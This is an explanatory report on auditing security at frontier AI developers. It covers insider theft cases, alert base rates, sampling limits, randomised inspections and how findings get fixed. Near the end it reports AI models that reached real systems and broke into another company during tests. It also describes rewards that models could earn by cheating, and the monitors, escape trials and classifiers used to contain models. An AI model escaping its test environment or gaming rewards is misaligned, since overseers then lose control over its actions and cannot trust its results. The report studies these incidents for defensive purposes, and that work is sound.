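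In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would, but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

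### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Small companies can have the same problem as Google. Xuechen Li was among the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI alleges that he copied trade secrets from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, then resigned three days later, having already accepted an offer from OpenAI. He allegedly renamed and compressed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. xAI also says he admitted the copying in writing, with his lawyer present.

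Li's work gave him access across all of xAI's technology. The company lists background checks, security training, encrypted laptops and a SOC 2 Type II report among its precautions, none of which is designed to stop an authorised person from copying files. On 11 August, ten days after Li left, xAI found the copying during a routine review of security logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*.

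In September 2025 a judge ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts temporarily for examination. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone. He could still object to parts of the order under his right against self-incrimination. No verdict against him has been reported. xAI also sued OpenAI, but the same judge dismissed that case in June 2026. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026).

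Both cases suggest that removing a leaver's access on the last day is too late. Even removing it at resignation would not have stopped Li's alleged copying, which took place three days earlier. A company should also review past logs whenever someone with sensitive access gives notice. If xAI had done so on 28 July, it could have confronted Li while he still worked there.

Ninety days is too short a period for this search. Ding's long series of uploads began 19 months before he resigned and ended almost eight months before, so two years of transfer logs would have covered all of it.

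### Broad access at OpenAI

Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article carried by NDTV, that many people had access to a great deal of OpenAI's internal information. Besides the shared code repository that the Hacktron researchers reached, OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, according to five people familiar with its practices. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

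Staff had raised such concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about addressing these concerns. In 2023 an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, but that limits the damage only if staff keep sensitive work out of those channels. Also in 2023, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with board members.

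In response, OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the world's most heavily targeted organisations and invests accordingly in defences against insiders, criminals and states. It said it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources agreed. It repeated that the shared repository holds no weights. Another source said that in August the executive in charge of a new security effort reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

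Reuters' sources are anonymous, and some may be describing arrangements that have since changed. But OpenAI's answers mostly concern the present and do not contradict the sources' account of the past. An auditor could check current access by taking 20 recent research documents and counting how many employees can open each one, and how many of those employees have worked on the project.

### How many alerts are real

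Since some people need access, companies also monitor how they use it. Detection software learns each account's normal activity and raises an alert about anything unusual, such as a large download at night.

Suppose 4 of the example developer's 4,000 accounts belong to malicious users, and an alarm flags 80 per cent of malicious users and 1 per cent of honest ones. On average, it will flag 3.2 of the 4 malicious users and about 40 of the 3,996 honest ones. Only around 7 per cent of the roughly 43 alerts will therefore identify a malicious user.

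Honest users outnumber malicious ones by about a thousand to one, so even a low false-alarm rate among honest users produces most of the alerts. This imbalance also determines which improvements are worth paying for.

| Alarm | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 3.2 | 40.0 | 7% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 3.8 | 40.0 | 9% |
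| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 3.2 | 4.0 | 44% |
| The original alarm, used only on 60 administrators, one of them malicious | 0.8 | 0.6 | 58% |

Reducing the alarm's false alerts helps far more than making it more sensitive, which has little effect. Watching a small group with powerful access also works well if malicious users are more common in that group, as in the last row. An access review makes this easier by shrinking the group. But watching only this group misses the other three malicious users, who may be stealing research ideas.

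These figures are for a single pass over the accounts. If the alarm runs every month and its errors are independent, it will flag about 450 honest employees, or one in nine, at least once in a year. Real errors are less evenly spread, because someone who likes to work at night will set off the alarm repeatedly.

Requiring a second warning sign reduces the false alerts. Suppose the second sign also catches 80 per cent of malicious users, and appears in 10 per cent of the honest people the alarm has already flagged. That leaves 2.6 real alerts and 4 false ones. But the company now misses more than a third of its malicious users.

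No company knows how many malicious users it has, so nobody can measure the 80 per cent directly. An auditor can estimate it by asking a few trusted employees to copy dummy files in different ways, including by copying three a day for several weeks. Delaney and colleagues ask for the same two numbers when an AI model does the monitoring: the share of known bad behaviour it flags and how often it raises false alarms. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that guarding against every insider threat is nearly impossible.

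### Investigating an alert

When 93 per cent of alerts are false, a company that dismissed everyone flagged would sack 40 honest people to remove 3 thieves. Ignoring the alerts would leave the thieves in place. The company should instead respond to an alert by checking records, starting with a check that is quick, private and cheap.

For each alert, an analyst checks whether an approved task explains the activity. At half an hour each, 43 alerts take about 22 hours. If this clears 33 innocent people and no thieves, seven of the ten people left are innocent, so the company should not yet publicly treat any of them as a suspect.

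For these ten, the investigators save the logs and search each person's earlier transfers before asking for an explanation. They should check the answer against the records, which Google seems not to have done on 8 December. They should also be wary of evidence that a friendly colleague could have supplied, such as Ding's badge scans, which were made by somebody else using his badge.

If the activity could expose weights, the company may have to suspend access before it knows what happened. It can make this easier on the person by suspending only the sensitive permissions, continuing full pay, and setting a deadline for its decision.

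### What the controls cost researchers

Approvals take time, much of it avoidable. If 30 actions a day each need ten minutes of a second person's time, the example developer spends 1,100 hours a year on them, or about half of one person's working year. Waiting for temporary access can take even longer. If 300 researchers each request it twice a week and wait 15 minutes each time, they lose 6,600 hours over 44 weeks, or more than three working years. Automatically approving routine requests would recover most of that time, but requests to copy weights should never be approved automatically.

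Besides taking up staff time, restricting access can cut researchers off from other teams' projects, where they often get ideas. NDTV notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open culture to attract staff and encourage breakthroughs. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. His remark helps explain the companies' behaviour but is a weaker justification for it, because few researchers need to copy weights to have ideas. A company can therefore be strict about weights and considerably more relaxed about most research notes.

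### Suspicion by nationality

Foreign governments recruit insiders, and Axios described employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them into spying. Some people conclude that companies should watch staff from those countries more closely.

Nationality is a far worse signal of malicious use than the alarm. Suppose 400 of the example developer's 4,000 staff come from one country, and two of the four malicious users are among them, which is five times as many as their share of staff would predict. Flagging everyone from that country would still wrongly flag 398 people and miss the other two malicious users.

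The Ding case also shows the risk of treating evidence of theft as evidence of work for a foreign government. Prosecutors said Ding committed the theft for China's government, but the judge found no indication at trial that any of his colleagues in China were affiliated with it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the same judge calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

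Rules about conduct and access work better than rules about nationality. Google limited network access for all employees travelling to certain countries, regardless of nationality. A company can require the same background check for everyone who administers weight storage. Delaney and colleagues also want a confidential channel for employees who think someone is targeting them. An employee whose family is under threat abroad is unlikely to use it if the company already treats that employee as a spy.

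### Staff who raise safety concerns

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Freedom Bunker (2026). In an open letter, the three denied mishandling anything or leaking to the press, and warned that abrupt dismissals were weakening the company's open culture. OpenAI denied in a memo that it had dismissed them for speaking out or raising safety concerns. No report at the time connected the dismissals with the recording devices at the company's offices.

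Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing which files the researchers opened, what the rules allowed and how OpenAI had treated other people who did the same. Both accounts could be sincere, because at a company where many documents are open to everyone, an employee may reasonably think that permission to open a file is permission to use it, while the security team disagrees. An access review helps because it requires the company to write down who may see what, and for what purpose, before anyone is in trouble.

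Monitoring burdens safety staff more than other employees. They read about other teams' projects, test models with reduced safeguards and collect evidence of problems, and software that looks for unusual access may flag all of this. If they look at less to avoid alerts, the company loses one of its ways of finding problems. Exempting them would also be a mistake, because a thief could then hide among them. Recording their approved tasks in advance is better, because the analyst can then clear most alerts in the first half hour.

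A good investigation already needs most of what fair procedure requires. Staff should know, in general terms, what the rules are and that the company logs their activity. Someone outside the employee's chain of command should decide the case, particularly if the employee has criticised a manager. Before any dismissal, the employee should see the main evidence and have a chance to answer it. They should then be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. The company should also log every search of an employee's records, because investigators can misuse their access too.

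An auditor can read ten closed cases, including some that ended in dismissal and some that the investigators dropped, to check whether similar conduct led to similar results and whether anyone opened a case shortly after the employee had raised a concern. She can also compare how often the company investigates people who have the same level of access but differ in nationality or team. With only a few dozen cases a year, a difference may be due to chance, so she should read the relevant files before she records a finding.

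## What a partial audit leaves unknown

The example developer's 45-day plan covers three of its six areas, and within those three the auditor checks some things only by sample. If she finds few faults, readers may judge the whole company by the parts she checked, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. To avoid this error, readers need to know what the audit could have missed.

### Four sources of residual gaps

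Residual gaps are weaknesses that remain after an audit. Some are known faults that the company hasn't fixed yet, which the auditor can list. The others are unknown and come from four sources.

| Source of the gap | At the example developer | How to recognise it in an audit report |
|---|---|---|
| Areas never examined | The software build pipeline | Compare the areas that have results with the full inventory. If there is no inventory, assume that some areas are missing |
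| Items outside the sample | Access grants whose approval nobody traced | Look for how many items the auditor checked, how many exist and how she chose them |
| Weaknesses the test could not detect | A firewall that lets through a kind of traffic nobody tried | Look for the method behind each result, and whether the auditor planted known faults to see if the test would find them |
| Changes after the audit | A firewall exception added a week later | Compare the date of each test with the dates of new models, sites and suppliers |

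Even a full inventory of a company's own systems can miss routes an attacker could use. Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic through other companies' business software, which such an inventory might well have left out.

Checking every item doesn't help if the test cannot detect the fault. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the regulator that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, calls this nonsampling risk. An auditor may use the wrong procedure, or see a fault and not recognise it. Under *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's general standard on evidence, interviews alone are not enough to conclude that a control works, and collecting more weak evidence does not make up for its poor quality. For example, trying to get through a firewall gives better evidence of whether it works than many interviews about it.

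Results also go out of date at different speeds. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to age fastest, findings about access controls and logging more slowly, and findings about who makes decisions slowest of all. Even slow changes add up. For example, if engineers change a random 2 per cent of the firewall's rules each week, about 41 per cent will have changed within six months. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails.

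### What a clean sample of 60 shows

The example developer's auditors spent three minutes on each of its 2,000 access grants, which was enough to ask whether anyone still needed the grant. Finding out who approved a grant, and whether that person had the authority, takes about an hour. Suppose an auditor does this for 60 grants, chosen at random before the company removes any, and finds that all 60 were properly approved.

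Some of the other grants could still be faulty. If a share *f* of all grants is faulty, the chance that 60 random draws miss every fault is (1 − *f*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *f* is about 4.9 per cent, or some 97 grants. With more faults than that, fewer than one sample in 20 would come out clean. The auditor can therefore state, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than about 97 grants are faulty. (The formula assumes a very long list. Allowing for the real length lowers the figure by about two.)

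Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. Their shortcut, the "rule of three", sets the upper limit on the rate of side effects at 3 divided by the number of patients, which is 5 per cent for 60 patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any such result how thorough the search was, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters a lot for access grants because forged approvals can hide faults. If the auditor's check catches only half of the faulty grants, the upper limit on the share that are faulty doubles to 9.7 per cent, or about 195 grants.

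Finding even one fault raises the limit considerably. The percentages below come from McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces an American accountants' guide.

| Grants checked at random | Faults found | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Out of 2,000 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | about 97 |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | about 154 |
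| 60 | 2 | 10.2% | about 204 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | about 20 |

Missing paperwork can have the same effect. If nobody can find the approval for two of the 60 grants, the auditor should recalculate the limit with both counted as faulty. It rises to 10.2 per cent, so she needs other evidence about those two before she reports a clean sample.

Financial auditors who plan to rely heavily on a control might accept a failure rate of up to 5 per cent, according to the PCAOB's sampling standard. That is reasonable for accounts, since a payment without a signature is often still valid. It is a poor guide for access to weights, because a thief needs only one faulty grant and will look for it. Eleven former staff still had working keys. If each key counts as one grant, a random sample of 60 grants would have missed all eleven about 72 per cent of the time. If only one grant were faulty, the auditor would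 have to check 1,900 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

An auditor who samples only from the company's list of access grants will never find a grant that is missing from it. She should also pick some recent logins from the cluster's records and check whether each has a matching grant on the list.

### Combining a priority sample with a random one

Suppose the auditor had instead picked the 60 most powerful grants, all held by administrators of weight storage, and found them in order. She would know more about the accounts that could do the most harm, but she would have no upper limit on the number of faulty grants among the other 1,940, because the calculation depends on every grant having the same chance of selection. If 100 contractors have faulty grants and she never picks a contractor, her sample will miss all of them. The PCAOB's evidence standard lets auditors select items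 because they are important or suspicious, but does not let them project the results onto the rest.

Companies tend to watch administrators more closely than contractors, so the unaudited grants are probably faulty more often than the most dangerous ones, which were audited. A clean result among the most dangerous grants is therefore not good evidence that the others are safe.

An auditor can combine prioritised checks with random sampling if she keeps the results separate. She checks every item for which she is unwilling to rely on a sample, then draws a random sample from the rest. With 60 hours, she could check the 20 most powerful grants and a random 40 of the other 1,980. If all 60 are in order, the upper limit on faulty grants among the 1,980 is 7.3 per cent, or about 145. That is looser than the limit of 97 she could have had with 60 random draws, but she knows that the 20 most powerful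 grants are in order.

Now suppose that three of the 20 powerful grants and two of the 40 sampled from the other 1,980 are faulty. The 5 per cent fault rate in the sample suggests 99 faults among the 1,980. Adding the three known ones gives a best estimate of 102, with an upper limit of about 300. Pooling the two groups to report 5 faults in 60, which suggests 167 in total, would be wrong because powerful grants make up a third of the pooled sample but only 1 per cent of the list.

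Whitehouse (2015) reported that the PCAOB was also studying whether to select some audits at random when it inspects audit firms. Its chairman asked whether this would support better inferences about how common poor audits were.

### The three areas outside the plan

In the original estimates, the build pipeline, the offices and the data centre accounted for about a third of the danger. After the company audits and fixes the other three areas, the yearly chance of theft through those falls to 6.4 per cent. The chance through the unaudited areas stays where it was:

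1 − 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.069

More than half of the remaining 12.8 per cent (6.9 percentage points) comes from places the audit did not cover. This is also the less reliable part of the total, because the team guessed it before the audit and has learned nothing since that would correct it.

Even the 12.8 per cent figure assumes that attackers keep trying the same routes. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) cites a warning by the risk researcher Vicki Bier and others that fixed estimates can overstate a safeguard's value because they leave out the ways an attacker could get round it.

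Suppose, in a simple model, that one attempt in five succeeds in each area before the audit. The yearly chances of a successful attempt in the three audited areas are 6, 5 and 3 per cent. These add up to 14 points, which corresponds to 0.7 attempts a year. The audit and the fixes reduce the 14 points to 6.5. The other three areas stay at 7 points, so the sum for all six falls from 21 to 13.5.

If the attackers then learn which areas the company audited, and all 0.7 attempts move to the build pipeline, where one in five still succeeds, the chance of a successful attack there rises from 4 per cent to 18 per cent. Adding 1 per cent for the offices and 2 per cent for the data centre brings the sum back to 21 per cent, so the company has gained nothing from 45 days of work. If only half the attackers move, the sum is about 17 per cent.

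In something close to the worst case, attackers learn which areas were audited and move to the unaudited pipeline. They gain little by moving if the pipeline is already as hard to break into as the audited areas have become, and some will lack the skills to attack it. But the audit plan is difficult to hide, because everyone the auditor interviews knows what she asked about, and a company that uses the same ranking every year will audit the same areas every year.

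### Choosing inspections at random

Security game theory studies how a defender with too few inspections should allocate them when an attacker may be watching. Suppose a company has two areas and can inspect only one in each period. A successful attack causes a loss of 10 in the first area and 4 in the second. An attack on an inspected area fails.

If the company always inspects the first area, an attacker who knows this will attack the second, and the company loses 4. Suppose it inspects the first area with probability *p* instead. An attack there now costs it 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on the second area costs 4 × *p*. The attacker picks whichever is larger, so the company does best when the two are equal:

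10 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*, so *p* = 10/14 = 5/7

The expected loss is then 4 × 5/7, or about 2.86, whichever of the two areas the attacker chooses. The odds of inspecting each area have to reflect its worth. If the company chose between them by tossing a coin, the attacker would choose the first area and the expected loss would be 5, which is worse than not randomising. A third area worth 2 would get no inspections, because an attacker can expect 2.86 from either of the first two.

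The result assumes that the attacker knows the odds but not the outcome of each draw, attacks once per period, and wants to cause the greatest loss. It also assumes that inspections never fail and that the company has valued both areas correctly.

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) extends this kind of model to any number of targets and adds a penalty for attackers who are caught. The model is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other then chooses its best response. The main example is a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records.

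A penalty can change the result. Suppose the attacker loses 7 if caught, and the company inspects the first area 60 per cent of the time and the second area 40 per cent. An attack on the first area is worth 10 × 0.4 − 7 × 0.6 = −0.2 to him, and an attack on the second is worth 4 × 0.6 − 7 × 0.4 = −0.4, so he does better not to attack. If the company always inspected the first area, he could take the 4 from the second without risk. Penalties matter more to employees, who can lose their jobs or go to prison, than to hackers working abroad for a state. Blocki and colleagues also count harsh punishment as a loss to the organisation, because employees who are afraid work less well.

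In practice, inspectors have different skills, and the person who searches a room for microphones may be unable to review code. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, by Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014), covers the case of several inspectors who can each check only some kinds of violation.

### Evidence from airports and roads

The police at Los Angeles International Airport have too few officers to watch every road that leads into it. They used to keep one checkpoint in place all day and move it daily in a fixed order, so an observer could predict the next location. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program that Pita, Jain and colleagues describe in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. It takes estimates of how much harm an attack by each road would do, calculates the best probabilities for choosing roads against several types of attacker, and uses them to draw a random schedule.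 In one illustration, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, and one road matters much less than the others. The program might choose the two important roads 70 per cent of the time and each of the other pairs 15 per cent of the time.

In the developers' own model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule were more effective than six that the police assigned to terminals with equal odds. Taylor and colleagues also report laboratory games in which paid volunteers played the attacker. ARMOR's schedules did better than assignment with equal odds in every version, including those where the volunteers could not observe the defence.

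Evidence from the airport is weaker. Police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints in January 2009, but Pita and colleagues caution that arrests there are not a controlled experiment. The police also received money for additional checkpoints, so the schedule may not explain the finds. Nobody can count the attacks that it deterred. Milind Tambe, who helped develop ARMOR, is a co-author of Taylor's evaluation. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a later account by the developers, the police used the program for another ten years after evaluating it internally, which suggests that they found it practical but not that it prevented an attack. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes similar programs that have scheduled American air marshals and Coast Guard patrols.

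A trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan provides better evidence, though it concerned drunk drivers. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2024), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned police stations to hold checkpoints either always on the most promising road or on three roads in random rotation. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, and they caught fewer drunk drivers over time because drivers learned their locations.

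Some of the danger may have moved to the daytime. CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, mentions signs that daytime accidents increased where checkpoints rotated. Banerjee and colleagues also found that the best plan depends on what offenders believe. If drivers had correctly understood the campaign from the start, the best plan would have been to run it for 20 days with 90 per cent of the checkpoints on the main road.

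The trial supports being unpredictable, but it didn't test the formula for the odds, and a state planning one theft may behave very differently from thousands of drivers. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) uses a setting closer to an audit of staff accounts. It tests a game-theoretic audit plan on access logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and compares it with simpler strategies. This comparison can show which plan is best if the model of the attacker is right, but it can't test that model.

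### Where random checks fit in an audit

Randomising makes sense only if inspections stop a large enough share of attacks. In the example with two areas, if an inspection stops only half of all attacks, an attacker can expect 5 from the first area even when the company always inspects it. That is more than the second area offers, so the company should inspect only the first. Randomising starts to help when inspections stop more than 60 per cent of attacks. The example developer expects its audits to remove between 30 and 60 per cent of the danger in an area, which is a good argument for its fixed order. The threshold is much lower for areas of similar value, for example 10 per cent if they were worth 10 and 9.

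The attacker may also know nothing about the plan. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate concerns about whether models like ARMOR's, in which the attacker observes the defender's strategy, suit every case. An attacker who doesn't know the plan and goes for the biggest prize would fail every time against a company that always inspects the first area, but the company would still lose 2.86 on average under the random plan. If every attacker either knows the plan or goes for the biggest prize, randomising is worthwhile only when the chance that the attacker knows the plan is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. An insider might well know the plan, but a criminal gang abroad probably wouldn't.

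The values are guesses too. Taylor and colleagues concede that arbitrary changes to them can change the best schedule arbitrarily, although ARMOR's schedules barely changed when they made every successful attack four times as damaging to the police. If the second area in the two-area example is really worth 8, the company's 5/7 plan loses 5.7 on average, compared with 4.4 under the right odds and 8 if it always inspected the first area.

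The biggest difference between an audit and a police checkpoint is that an audit has lasting effects. A key that the company has disabled stays disabled, whereas a road is open again once the police leave. This favours auditing in order of priority the first time and using random selection for repeated checks, such as office sweeps, seal inspections and log reviews.

A company that suspects someone is watching its auditors could also randomise part of a first audit. The example developer could spend 35 days on administrator access and the outbound rules as planned, then draw lots to decide which area gets the other ten. Each area's chance would be proportional to its danger: 30 per cent for contractors, 40 for the build pipeline, 20 for the data centre and 10 for the offices. If a short audit is as useful per day as a full one, this removes about 0.7 points less on average than always choosing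 the contractors, but an attacker can no longer rely on any area being left alone. The draw seems worthwhile for a company whose previous audit plan leaked, but hardly so for one that has never had an audit.

A computer should select the random audits, since people are bad at choosing randomly. There should also be a limit on how often managers can postpone an inconvenient audit. ARMOR lets the police override its schedule, but warns them when they force an unlikely choice or forbid a likely one.

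### A model scope statement

A scope statement sets out what an audit covered and what a reader can conclude from it. The example developer's might read as follows.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Standard | RAND's SL3 controls, for the areas listed below only. AI Assurance Level 1. |
| Areas examined | Administrator access to weight storage (15 days), outbound network rules (20 days), and outside evaluators and contractors (10 days). The company estimates that these areas held two-thirds of the yearly danger of theft. |
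| Depth | The auditor checked whether anyone needed each of the 2,000 access grants, and traced the approval of 60 that she drew at random. She compared all 500 of the past year's departures with the training cluster's user list. She tried all 101 forbidden connections between network segments. |
| Dates | All tests took place between 11 January and 12 March 2027. |
| Areas not examined | The software build pipeline, the offices and the data centre. |
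| Other exclusions | Sabotage, unauthorised use of training compute, theft of research ideas, and suppliers' own systems. |
| Conditions | The results lapse if the company opens a new route out of the training cluster, stores weights at a new site or replaces its login system. |
| Conclusions a reader may draw | On the test dates, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than about 97 of the 2,000 access grants lacked proper approval. |
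| Conclusions a reader may not draw | That the company meets SL3. That nobody has stolen its weights. That the areas not examined are safe. That the areas examined have no other faults. |

The statement should give the dates of the tests, because a report may appear months later. It should also define any class of attacker that the audit leaves out, since the dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was largely about who counted as an insider. It should go on the first page, where people who read only the summary will see it.

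A company may fear that publishing so many disclaimers will make it look worse than a rival with a vague certificate, and it probably will if no other company publishes them. This is a good reason for the standard report structure that Brundage and colleagues propose, which would require every auditor to state the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

### What the company can publish

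Blocki and colleagues apply to audits the cryptographic principle that a method should provide security even if everyone knows how it works. Television stations and national magazines covered ARMOR, one example of such a method, and experts thought the publicity helped deter attackers.

The principle applies to the method and the odds, but not to the outcome of each draw. In the two-area example, the company loses nothing by announcing that it inspects the first area five times in seven, because the expected loss of 2.86 is calculated for an attacker who already knows this. If the company also announced each period's choice in advance, the attacker would always attack the other area, and the expected loss would double to 5.71. A company can therefore publish how it selects areas and items, but should keep the selection secret until the check is over.

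Most of the model statement is safe to publish on this basis. An attacker who reads that the auditor traced 60 of 2,000 approvals doesn't learn which 60. The public version should leave out fixed thresholds, such as the transfer size that sets off an alarm, because a thief could stay just below them. If the company also checked some smaller transfers at random, publishing the threshold would do less damage.

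The list of areas not examined is the hardest part of an audit statement to publish, because readers need it most but it would also help attackers choose where to move. A list written in broad terms reveals little about how to get in, since any capable attacker knows that a developer has offices and a build pipeline, but it does reveal that nobody has checked them recently.

Leaving out the list of unaudited areas would be worse, because a company could then audit only its three safest areas and publish an excellent result. It is better to make the list less useful to attackers. Before publishing, the company can spend a day looking at each excluded area and fix the problems it finds. It can also announce that it will check some of those areas, chosen at random, over the following months, without giving dates. An attacker who reads in April that nobody has audited the build pipeline then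 cannot assume this is still true in May.

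## Fixing the findings and deciding when to audit again

Suppose the example developer's audit ends with 48 findings. The engineers who have to fix them also keep the training cluster running, so the company needs to decide what order to fix them in.

### Which findings to repair first

A finding is more urgent if someone outside the company can exploit it. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman advises companies to start by assessing internet-facing services, login systems, software release programs and systems with sensitive data. The same order makes sense for repairs.

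Rating each finding separately is not enough, because small weaknesses can combine. OpenAI's president, Brockman, had an AI agent check his personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. He thought many were probably harmless alone, but he could imagine an attacker chaining them with others.

The auditor marks each finding on the attack graph. At the example developer, a former engineer could log in to the cluster with an old key, read a checkpoint and send it to rented storage at an approved cloud address. Disabling the old keys would block this path, but an intruder with a current employee's key could still send data to rented storage at an approved address.

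| Finding | Who could use it | Temporary block | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven former staff have working keys | Anyone who holds one of the keys | Disable the keys (1 hour) | Link the cluster's user list to the record of leavers (15 days) |
| Nine approvals cover a whole cloud provider | Anyone on the cluster | Open them only for scheduled transfers (2 hours) | Approve only the company's own storage accounts (5 days) |
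| A backup program copies checkpoints to an office server | Anyone who takes over that server | Stop the program and delete the copies (2 hours) | Build a backup inside the guarded segment (8 days) |
| An analyst took 15 hours to stop a large transfer | Anyone already sending data out | Telephone the analyst about every such alert (1 hour) | Cut off large transfers automatically (10 days) |
| 23 approved destinations have no known owner | Anyone on the cluster | Block them and see who complains (1 hour) | Find an owner for each or delete it (6 days) |

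The five blocks take seven hours, and the lasting repairs take 44 days of work. The company can apply every block on the first day, then start the lasting repairs with the findings whose blocks are easiest to bypass or most disruptive.

OpenAI used the same approach on a much larger scale after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a narrower, safer way to run code, then decided which workloads could resume, one by one.

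A temporary block needs an owner and an expiry date. Otherwise a frustrated engineer may lift it, or it may stay for years while staff find ways round it.

### Owners, deadlines and retests

Each finding needs one named owner with the authority to change the system. If a finding completes a path to the weights, the example developer might allow one day to block that path and 30 days to fix the underlying problem. It might allow 90 days to fix all other findings. Only a senior manager who doesn't run the affected system should be able to extend a deadline, and each extension should have an end date.

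Before the repair starts, the owner and the auditor should agree on an exit criterion, which is the test result that will close the finding. For example, the criterion could be that dummy accounts for one employee and one contractor cannot access the cluster 24 hours after their departures are recorded, rather than something as vague as "improve the process for leavers".

That test also shows why auditors should close a finding only after a retest. Once an engineer has disabled the eleven keys, a new comparison with the list of leavers will find nothing wrong. But the next person to leave will still have a working key, and only the dummy accounts will reveal it. For each confirmed flaw, Brockman recommends a focused patch, a check that the flaw can no longer be reproduced, and a regression test, which repeats the check automatically after later changes. Someone who didn't make the repair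 should retest it and look for the same fault elsewhere, such as in another system with its own user list.

A company can also close a finding by dismissing it as a false alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. In April the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and required every repaired task to pass a new review before reuse. An auditor should therefore retest repaired findings and reopen a random sample of dismissed ones.

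### Anthropic's programme from April 2026

Anthropic's account is probably the fullest public record of a frontier developer's security repairs. In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its use of AI agents had outgrown its access controls.

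Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also moved from training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its clusters to block outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. It also retired old shared services, isolated workloads more strictly and logged more activity on each machine.

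These are the right kinds of repair, and they match much of what a first audit of networks and accounts would check. But the description includes no figures or test results. The same wording could describe a company that had cut standing access from 500 accounts to 450 or one that had cut it to 20. The exit criteria are not public either, so outsiders cannot tell how much "most teams" had achieved.

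### The gap in evaluations

Anthropic says the work missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. The company monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally it only had software review a sample of the transcripts afterwards. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which models under test had reached real computer systems because an outside evaluator's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that such sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for live monitoring to have stopped them.

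Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents. That is fair with respect to its own networks, but the company also admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Evaluators should verify before every test that the environment is closed, and should first have the model try to escape under close supervision. During the test, a monitor should end any run that exceeds its permitted limits. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks suspicious actions before they run.

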